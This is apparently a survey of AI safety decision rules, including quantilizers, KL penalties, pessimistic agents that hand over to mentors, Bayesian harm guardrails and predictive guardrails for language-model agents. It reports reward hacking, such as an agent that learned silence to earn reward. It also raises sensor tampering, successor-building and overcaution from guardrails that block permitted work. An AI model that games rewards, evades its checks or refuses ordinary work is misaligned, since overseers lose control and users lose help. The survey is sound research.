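The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, and nobody has to know which actions are costly.

Taylor also showed that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher estimated utility. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including when only one action is costly, so no action a may have a probability above D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest estimated utility within these limits by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as its limit allows, then doing the same for the next action, until the probabilities sum to 1.

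In the safety-check example, the trusted distribution could be a random draw from the plans that pass. To show what the agent gives up, suppose the gains from safe plans are spread evenly between 0 and 20, with an average of 10, and an unsafe plan still loses 1,000.

| How the agent chooses among passing plans | Average gain if safe | Chance of an unsafe plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
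| At random | 10 | 0.11% | 8.9 |
| At random from the top third | 16.7 | 0.33% | 13.3 |
| At random from the top 10% | 19 | 1.1% | 7.7 |
| At random from the top 1% | 19.9 | 11% | −93 |
| Highest score | 20 | 63% | −627 |

Drawing from the top third is about the best a quantilizer can do here. It gives up about 3.3 of the highest possible gain to keep the risk low.

The guarantee covers hidden costs, but not every kind of error in the estimates. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, considers actions that may also have hidden benefits. If both the costs and the benefits are unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. The trusted distribution may look acceptable because a large hidden benefit of some low-ranked action offsets the harm from top-ranked actions. A quantilizer would keep the harm and drop the benefit. If the hidden costs are limited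 but the benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilization.

Carey also tested quantilizers on a car-driving task, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game. In pinball, a program could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Quantilizers did better than full optimisers on all three tasks by the designer's real standard. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only when q was 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory predicted the best results in pinball, the only task in which hidden rewards could not be positive.

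Quantilization also needs a trusted distribution that is already safe enough, and it works poorly over repeated choices. An agent that draws from the top 10% ten times can make a harmful sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a similar limit. They first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then train it further to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the original model is the *base policy*. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the base policy β:

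KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / β(a)).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the best policy under such a penalty. If w is the weight of the penalty, the new probability of each action is proportional to

β(a) × exp(reward of a / w).

Suppose the base policy takes a harmful action 0.1% of the time, and the action earns 10 more reward than any alternative. The action's probability rises to about 0.3% with w = 10 and to about 96% with w = 1.

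A limit on KL divergence is looser than a quantilizer's limit because it applies to an average over actions, not to each action. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from its trusted distribution, and can raise a 0.1% chance of harm to at most 1%. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the same 0.1% chance to about 43%.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a further problem that arises when the base policy only imitates the people the designers trust. Suppose those people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule the action out and so gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted people, because it sometimes does what they never would.

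Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem can be severe in new situations. Their imitator assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. One hypothesis is that people will behave as usual until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, this hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the ordinary one, so no amount of data can count against it. If it takes 20 more bits to describe than the ordinary hypothesis, it keeps about a millionth of that hypothesis's weight. After the event, an agent can pursue the reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long it continues and however safe the trusted people are.

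More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extraordinarily slowly as the data grows. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a student's replies were. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a steady half mark. Switching to silence used most of the budget, and staying silent used little more. Another language model that compared the conversations preferred the original model's teaching to the agent's 85% of the time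 with a budget of 10, and 89% with a budget of 20.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that nobody could build. Cohen and colleagues think it is still a warning about real systems as their predictions become more careful and allow for more possibilities.

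Their solution is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so a KL limit based on the imitator is at least as strict as one based on the people themselves. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. It needs to ask less often over time. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it could prevent an agent from fully using superhuman abilities.

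### Limited optimisation and expected utility

Correcting estimates with a prior requires no new rule. An agent that maximises expected utility should already use the expected value of each option given all its evidence, including how noisy its estimates are.

Quantilization is harder to fit into expected utility, because an agent with a complete model of its errors would never need to choose at random. In the safety-check example, suppose the agent knows that any unsafe plans that pass will rank highest. It can then choose the eighth-highest plan, which is unsafe only if at least eight unsafe plans have passed. The chance of that is about one in 120,000, and the choice is worth about 19.8, compared with 13.3 for the best quantilizer.

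But the agent needs to know where the unsafe plans rank. If some rank lower, the eighth-highest plan may be unsafe. A quantilizer's guarantee holds wherever the unsafe plans rank, so the agent gives up 6.5 for protection against being wrong about their position.

In Carey's version of the problem, the agent applies maximin across all the hidden costs under which the trusted distribution would still be acceptable. An agent with well-founded credences about those costs can do better by using them. A defender of expected utility can also raise the usual objection to maximin, that the agent is preparing for costs it has no reason to expect.

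A designer can also maximise expected utility when deciding whether to build a quantilizer and which q to use. The best q depends on the possible gains and losses and on how dangerous the trusted distribution is. If 1.1% of the passing plans were unsafe instead of 0.11%, no value of q would make going ahead better than holding back. The designer therefore still has to estimate the overall risk of the trusted distribution, but not the risk of each plan. They can estimate this overall risk from past choices, unless the harm is so rare that it has never happened.

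## Artificial agents that hold back when a credible model predicts harm

A designer can't use past choices to estimate the chance of a harm that has never happened. Since 2020, computer scientists have proposed several artificial agents that try to avoid such harms by holding back, or by handing over to someone else, when a credible model of the world predicts a bad outcome.

Most of these agents are Bayesian. A Bayesian agent starts with a credence in each of many models (its prior). It multiplies each credence by the probability that the model assigned to what the agent observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 (its posterior). An agent that only maximised expected utility would average each action's expected utility across the models, weighted by the posterior, and choose the action with the highest average. The proposals add a rule to this calculation or replace it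 with a different one.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Much of this work goes back to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The paper's agent ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest (maximin expected utility).

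Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in a model on which the chance of safety is 0.999, and 0.1 in one on which it is 0.959. If β is 0.8, the agent keeps only the optimistic model, on which going ahead is worth 8.99, so it goes ahead. If β is 0.95, it has to keep both models and values going ahead at −31.41, the value on the pessimistic model, so it holds back.

A pessimistic agent avoids trying anything new, so it learns little. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, either a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor in proportion to its credences, then calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over when every plan has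 a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of its asking for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that a computer can check for within limits fixed in advance, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

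(1 − β) / w(E).

Here w(E) is the agent's prior credence in a false model in which the world works as it really does until E happens, and the reward is zero forever after. Until E happens, the false model fits the data as well as the true one, so no observation can lower the agent's credence in it relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the false model in its set, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it.

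Hypotheses of this kind were a danger in Cohen and colleagues' later work on imitation. Here they are the source of the agent's caution.

By the same formula, the agent must be very pessimistic when w(E) is small. If w(E) is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the probability below 1%. The agent must then choose actions that are acceptable under almost every model it has not ruled out, however far-fetched. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, which would raise the agent's credence in both the true model and the false one.

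Even a very pessimistic agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The agent uses expected utility to value each plan within each model. The cut-off β, the minimum across models and the rules for calling the mentor are additions to expected utility. Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent could be run only with a very simple collection of models.

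### A limit on the harm predicted by any credible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if its estimated chance of harm is above some limit. They illustrate the choice of estimate with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. The average of the members' estimates may be too low, because the correct member may be in the minority, but the highest estimate can never be lower than the correct member's.

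In practice, theories differ in credibility, so the guardrail uses only the more credible ones. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the agent in the standard example has four theories.

| Theory | Credence | Chance of harm | Highest α at which the theory counts |
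|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2% | 0.33 |
| C | 0.08 | 1% | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | 15% | 0.02 |

The average chance of harm is 0.5%, as in the standard example. If α is 0.1, only A and B count, and the guardrail's estimate is 0.2%, below the average. If α is 0.01, D counts as well, and the estimate is 15%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would therefore allow the project when α is 0.1 and block it when α is 0.01.

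The formal result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories that count,

at every step and for every action under consideration, provided that

α < δ × (prior credence in the true theory).

The proof uses one divided by the agent's credence in the truth. This quantity never rises on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and make money on average, so the chance must be at most one in 20. Likewise, the chance that the agent's credence in the truth ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, the true theory always stays among those the agent considers, and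 the highest estimate can't be lower than the true one.

The result doesn't require independent observations, so it applies even when the agent's own actions affect what it sees. But the true theory must be on the agent's list, and the designer needs a lower limit on the agent's prior credence in that theory without knowing which one it is. If that credence is one in a million and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.00000005. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that holds once the agent has seen enough data, without specifying how much is enough.

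A variable might record whether harm has occurred, or only whether a sensor has reported harm. While the sensor works, more data can't settle which theory is right, because both fit equally well. If α is small enough, the guardrail uses both theories, so it can block the agent's first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided that tampering is itself harmful under the first theory.

The guardrail is a chance constraint that must hold on every credible theory. It does not itself maximise expected utility, but an agent using it can still do so among the actions that pass. A 1% limit happens to be close to the break-even point in the standard example, where the highest acceptable chance of harm is 1 in 101. If the loss were 10,000, the same limit would allow projects with a large expected loss.

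### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of ten levers, or arms. Each arm has ten visible features that are either on or off. A hidden list determines which features add points. Pulling an arm gives one point on average for each listed feature that is on, with some random noise. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible lists and updates on the points it receives.

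If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 games of at most 25 steps for each guardrail. They compared their rule with a guardrail that used the agent's average estimate of harm, and with one that used the true chance of harm, which an agent would not normally know.

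With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very few actions, and many games ended in explosions. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as plain averaging, sometimes doing better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. These results give little reason to prefer the more complicated rule to an average.

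The limit on harm mattered as much as the choice of estimate. With a limit of 10% per step, even the cheating guardrail let many agents die. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 steps would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

The guarantee is also hard to use in this game. Each list has a prior credence of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and at 1/1,024 or above there is no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues found that when α was large, the rule overestimated harm much more often than the guarantee required. These overestimates came mostly from safer actions, where they were less useful. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

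Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since a simple theory that fits all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that some overcaution is unavoidable when a language model can produce any finite text and no algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. In that case, a computer program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often permitted outputs would be blocked in practice.

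Another open problem is that a real system would only approximate the posterior, and the agent might learn to find actions whose danger the approximation misses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution, a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The predictor also serves as its own guardrail, and the system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold compared with staying silent.

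A threshold on log-odds compares risks by their ratio. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the log-odds by about 1.6, while raising it from 20% to 50% increases them by about 1.4. An expected-utility maximiser would consider the second change far worse, because it adds 30 percentage points of risk instead of 0.4. If holding back carried no risk, as in the standard example, any risk from going ahead would exceed every finite threshold.

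The safety argument from Bengio and colleagues covers the harm that the ideal posterior would predict from the data, which may differ from the actual harm. It excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. In the terms used here, they aim to ensure that the system reports its apparent safety honestly, but this would not show how far apparent safety is from real safety.

### Golden Handcuffs

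Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from a single prior, without taking the minimum over a set of models. The agent's actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little left to gain from a new scheme and believes it could lose a great deal.

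Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent expects to go on earning 0.9 per step. A new scheme might raise this to 1 or lower it to −1,000 from then on. By the ordinary break-even formula, the agent should try the scheme only if it thinks the chance of the loss is below about 1 in 10,000. So far, the agent is an expected-utility maximiser with an unusual prior.

Ebtekar and Cohen add two rules for handing over to a mentor. At random times, which become rarer, a mentor takes control for a while so that the agent can learn from what it does. A mentor also takes over for a step whenever the value of the agent's best plan, an average of future rewards that gives more weight to earlier ones, is −1 or less. If the agent gives probability p to a permanent reward of −L and otherwise expects to earn 1, its best plan is worth 1 − (L + 1)p. The mentor then takes over if

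p ≥ 2 / (L + 1),

or about 0.2% when L is 1,000.

The rule about −1 departs from expected utility because the agent gives up the plan it ranks highest. It applies only when every available plan looks bad. In the standard example, the agent could always hold back and get 0, so no mentor would take over. In an unprecedented situation, though, the loss might follow whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing can have a low value.

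The capability theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, leaving out any that it hardly ever consults. Let N(T) be the number of the first T steps at which the agent's expected future reward is lower than that of the best mentor by at least some small amount ε. Then

E[N(T)] / T^(2/3 + ε) → 0 as T grows.

The share of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than a mentor therefore shrinks towards zero. So does the share of steps at which a mentor is in control. Cohen and Hutter had proved that their agent would eventually match its mentor, but not how fast.

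The safety theorem again concerns an event E that has never happened. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether E has just occurred. There is a constant C such that, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E while following its own plan unless a mentor has caused it before. The reason is much the same as for the pessimistic agent. The prior includes every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Some of these match the past perfectly and switch to −L for ever once E happens. The simpler E is, the more weight they have, and the larger L is, the less weight they need in order to outweigh everything else.

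The mentors only have to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves, and don't have to recognise one in advance. If L is well above the minimum, E has to happen many times before the agent will cause it on its own.

The two guarantees pull against each other. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the agent needs. If K(E) + C is 100, L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. But the expected number of times a mentor takes over for safety is at most

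[L / (1 − γ)] × ln(1 / w),

where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before and w is the prior credence in the true environment. With L at 10³⁰, this limit is too high to be of any practical use, although the actual number might be much lower. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether some value of L gives a workable balance.

Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several other limits:

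- Nobody can compute the agent's prior exactly. A version that guards only against events a computer can detect quickly would still be very slow.
- The agent avoids good novelty as well as bad. If a success would take abilities that no mentor has, the agent may never achieve it.
- The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

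The theory also measures novelty oddly, counting a moment as novel if a short program could pick it out. "The millionth step" is a short description, so with a large enough L, the agent would hand over at that step even if nothing unusual had happened.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that keep some of their uncertainty as a set of possibilities and apply maximin to that set instead of averaging over it.

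### Whether an agent can stop asking for help

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent both ask for help less and less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that an agent can't always do this safely. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over time. It never observes the chances and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

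In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor, summed over all steps, falls to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The method needs no prior over models of the world, only a way to measure how similar two situations are.

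*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects. The agent's total shortfall in reward and the number of times it asks for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

### SafeCommit

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, apply a similar rule to software agents that act on stored memories. In their example, someone asks an agent to delete temporary files and send a confirmation message. The agent's memory lists one directory as disposable and one address as approved. Both records might be correct, the directory might now hold shared results, or an attacker might have planted the address. Deleting is unsafe in the second case and sending is unsafe in the third, so the agent is not allowed to do either yet. It first runs a harmless check, such as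 looking up who owns the directory.

SafeCommit scores each possible world by how badly it fits the evidence and discards those that score above a cut-off. The designers set the cut-off using past cases in which they know the truth, so that the agent keeps the true world at least, say, 95% of the time. The agent may take an action only if it is safe in every remaining world. It can therefore act unsafely only when the true world is missing, which happens at most 5% of the time. Any chance that the agent's original list omits the true world adds to this limit.

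Expected utility plays a small part in SafeCommit. Among the actions that pass, the agent can choose the one with the highest reward, minus a penalty for severe side effects. The rule that an action must be safe in every remaining world is an addition to expected utility, and so is the way the agent chooses checks. An expected-utility maximiser would value a check by how much it improves the decision, while SafeCommit rates a check by how many action-blocking worlds it is likely to rule out, relative to its cost.

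Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulator, without a language model. Each case had three to six possible worlds and three possible actions, and the agent could run up to two checks, which were always accurate. They averaged the results over ten runs of 4,000 cases. The last column of the table uses the payoffs of the standard example: 10 for a completed task, −1,000 for an unsafe action and 0 for doing nothing.

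| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action | Value per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | −406.1 |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | −38.5 |
| SafeCommit without checks, 5% target | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | −20.5 |
| SafeCommit, 5% target | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | −16.3 |
| SafeCommit, 1% target | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 3.9 |

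SafeCommit did better than the simpler methods at every target, and most of the gain in completed tasks came from its checks. But with these payoffs, an agent with a 5% target would do better by never acting. The rule keeps the rate of unsafe actions below the target, but someone still has to choose a target that suits the stakes.

The limit also applies to all cases, including those in which the agent does nothing. An agent deciding whether to act needs to know how often its actions are unsafe when it does act. Without checks, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2% of cases, and about 5.3% of those actions were unsafe, compared with a target of 5%.

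When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world off the list of candidates in about 10% of cases, the share of unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%. Better calibration can't correct this, because the same unsafe action may look right in every world that remains.

### Guardrails on language-model agents

The simplest version of such a threshold is an instruction to stop when in doubt. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested agents based on 12 language models, telling them they could quit a task if they lacked confidence. With explicit instructions to quit, safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The models had no stated probabilities or payoffs, so the level of doubt that led to quitting was left to each model.

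Other guardrails predict an action's results before the agent takes it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's version of the Python programming language. The change gets a project running but breaks other services that depend on the old version. In SafePred, a second language model predicts the short-term and long-term results of each proposed action and lists the safety rules the action would break. A formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent has to propose a different action.

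Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, the agent followed the safety rules in 99% of tasks with SafePred, up from 87% without it, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages, it followed the safety rules in 97.6% of tasks, up from 54.8%, and completed 97.6%, up from 63.1%. The guardrail could improve both safety and completion because it also advised the agent on how to change its plan.

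Later tests with newer models gave more mixed results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for predictions but ignore them, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. They tested four language models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. The table compares agents with no predictions to those with the compulsory check.

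| Model | Office safety score (0–100) | Office completion score (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check improved the safety scores of all four models in office work, but it usually reduced how much work they completed. In household tasks, it helped only Gemini. Optional predictions lowered the office safety scores of Qwen and GLM and slightly raised those of the other two. Agents with the compulsory check used about 6.3 times as much text per office task as agents without predictions, and about 3.2 times as much per household task.

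The results were mixed partly because the predictions were often poor. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded tasks and found that a model could miss many dangers and still have high overall accuracy, because most actions were safe. Several models missed considerably more dangers when predicting the risk of later actions instead of the next one.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the predictions to see whether their content mattered. With Qwen on office work, they kept the verdict of "risky" or "not risky" but replaced the explanation with unrelated text. The safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, while the completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the verdicts too, the safety score reached 90.1 and the completion score dropped to 13.7, probably because most proposed actions were safe and the reversed check blocked them. A guardrail can therefore get a high safety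 score by preventing the agent from doing much, as the exploding-bandit guardrail did with a small α.

Accurate predictions didn't solve the problem either. In another version, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because an action that was harmless by itself could still be followed by an unsafe one.

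Each of these guardrails applies a threshold to a risk estimate instead of calculating expected utility, and leaves the language model to weigh the benefits in its own way. When the agent is free to ignore the estimate, a low estimate can make it less careful. In one of the office tasks, an agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further.

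## Does an added threshold lead to inconsistent choices over time?

Most rules that add a threshold depart from expected utility, and the main argument against them is that they can lead an agent to make a *dominated* series of choices. Each choice may look sensible by itself, but together they leave the agent worse off, whatever happens, than another series it could have chosen.

### Dutch books and money pumps

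A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.995 that a project is safe and 0.01 that it is not, and will pay its credence times the prize for any bet. It would pay 995 for a bet that returns 1,000 if the project is safe, and 10 for a bet that returns 1,000 if it is not. It would then have spent 1,005 and would get back 1,000 whether or not the project is safe. An agent whose betting prices obey the laws of probability can't lose this way.

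The argument assumes that for each bet there is one price at which the agent would either buy or sell. Hill sees no reason why a rational agent must have such a price. An agent whose set of probabilities runs from 0.985 to 0.999 might pay at most 985 for the bet on safety and sell it for no less than 999. For the bet against safety, its highest buying price would be 1 and its lowest selling price 15. If it buys both bets, it spends at most 986 and gets back 1,000, and if it sells both, it receives at least 1,014 and pays out 1,000.

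Hill also lets the prices depend on the stakes, so the agent might use a narrower set of probabilities for smaller bets. The agent still avoids a sure loss as long as one probability, such as 0.995, is in every set. Under that probability, each trade the agent accepts has an expected value of at least zero, so the trades can't add up to a sure loss.

A *money pump* exploits circular preferences. If an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, it will pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up with A again and less money. Maximin expected utility and Buchak's theory avoid this because they give each act a single value and rank acts by that value, so the ranking can't be circular.

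Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives an example in which cautious agents do end up with less than they could have guaranteed themselves. An agent first chooses between 1 for certain and a gamble that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. It then chooses between 1 for certain and a gamble that pays 3 if it doesn't rain. An agent that looks only at the worst outcome takes the certain 1 both times and ends up with 2, but gambling both times would have given it 3 whatever the weather. An agent with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² and a credence of 0.5 in rain makes the same choices, and so does one that follows maximin expected utility with credences in rain from 0.3 to 0.7.

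These agents lose out only if they consider each choice separately. An agent that already holds the bet on rain, and takes it into account, can add the second bet and be sure of 3. If it foresees this, it will take both bets. The case is harder when the agent learns something between its choices.

### Ellsberg's urn in two steps

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) uses Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, to show how new information can reverse a cautious agent's preference. Suppose an agent follows maximin expected utility, considers every possible mix of black and yellow, and values money in proportion to its amount. After someone draws a ball, the agent learns whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent may change its bet.

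When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it updates every probability function in its set. If the urn has no black balls, the ball must be red. If it has 60, the chance of red is 30/90. The chance of red therefore ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3.

| | Lowest value of "red or yellow" | Lowest value of "black or yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | $33 | $67 |
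| After learning that the ball is not yellow | $33 | $0 |

Suppose "black or yellow" costs $1 and "red or yellow" is free. The agent pays the $1. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the agent switches its bet to red, and would pay up to $33 to do so. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. So even if switching is free, the agent ends up with the winnings from "red or yellow" minus $1, whatever the colour of the ball.

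"Black or yellow" was attractive because it had a 2/3 chance of winning however many of the 60 balls were black. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the bet's chance of winning depends on the unknown number of black balls. An agent that obeyed the sure-thing principle would have ignored the yellow prize from the start.

The blog post *Why you must maximize expected utility* defends the independence axiom on similar grounds. If one possible result of an experiment would make an act more attractive, and the other would make it no less attractive, the agent should find the act more attractive before learning the result. The maximin agent violates this principle. It would prefer red if the result were "not yellow" and would value the two bets equally if the result were "yellow", yet it starts out preferring "black or yellow".

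A limit on the chance of disaster can cause the same trouble even when all the probabilities are known. An agent with a limit of 0.1% would accept a 10% chance of having to carry out the project in the standard example, but would refuse the project itself. Suppose a contract carries that 10% chance and has a fee of 5 for withdrawing. The agent signs, planning to go through with the project if required. But if the project is required, the agent's limit rules it out, so the agent withdraws and pays the fee, which leaves it worse off than if it had never signed.

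### Planning ahead and refusing evidence

An agent can avoid these losses by predicting its later choices. In the contract example, it would foresee that it will withdraw, so it would not sign. In the urn example, it would foresee that it will switch to red, so it would not pay $1 for "black or yellow".

But an agent that plans ahead in this way may prefer to avoid free evidence. Suppose it can find out whether the ball is yellow before it bets. If it doesn't find out, it will bet on "black or yellow", which it values at $67. If it does, it knows that it will choose red over black, which amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", which it values at $33. It would therefore pay up to $33 not to find out, whereas by Good's theorem an expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free evidence.

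Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it absurd to refuse free information, especially since the usual reason for using a set of probabilities is a lack of information. This would also be a bad trait in an agent responsible for safety, which might turn down a free inspection because of how it would act on the result.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi argues that the agent's problem is that it can't commit itself, not that it dislikes information. If it could commit in advance to "black or yellow", it wouldn't object to learning whether the ball was yellow. More generally, an agent that can commit to any plan can commit to ignoring the evidence, so having the evidence can't make it worse off.

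Siniscalchi changes the example so that information is useful. Without the information, the agent can bet only on "red or yellow" or on black alone. With it, the agent can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow, and otherwise choose between red and black.

| | Value of the agent's best plan |
|---|---|
| No information | $33 |
| Information, with the power to commit | $67 |
| Information, without the power to commit | $33 |

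If the agent can commit, it plans to bet on black whenever the ball isn't yellow, and the information is worth $33. Without commitment, it knows it will choose red, and the information is worth nothing. Siniscalchi mentions another example in which being unable to commit reduces the value of information without eliminating it.

People often limit their own options, as when a smoker throws away cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a smoker can't reason away an addiction, whereas an agent can change how it makes decisions if it dislikes the results. Siniscalchi answers that the agent may have kept its preferences after careful thought, and that nobody has a principled way to say which urges a person must accept. His answer works for people who find they have these preferences, but it is less helpful to someone still deciding whether to adopt a safety threshold, who can avoid the need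 for commitment by not adopting one.

### Sticking to the plan

An agent could instead make a plan at the start and carry it out, even if it would later prefer to choose differently. In the urn example, it would bet on "black or yellow" and stay with black after learning that the ball wasn't yellow. It would not end up with a dominated result, and it would have no reason to avoid the information.

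Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a way to make the agent's beliefs fit its plan. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it discards the probability functions that would make it switch, which here are those that originally gave black a chance below 1/6. On the remaining functions, the chances of red and black both run from 1/3 to 2/3, so the agent has no reason to abandon black.

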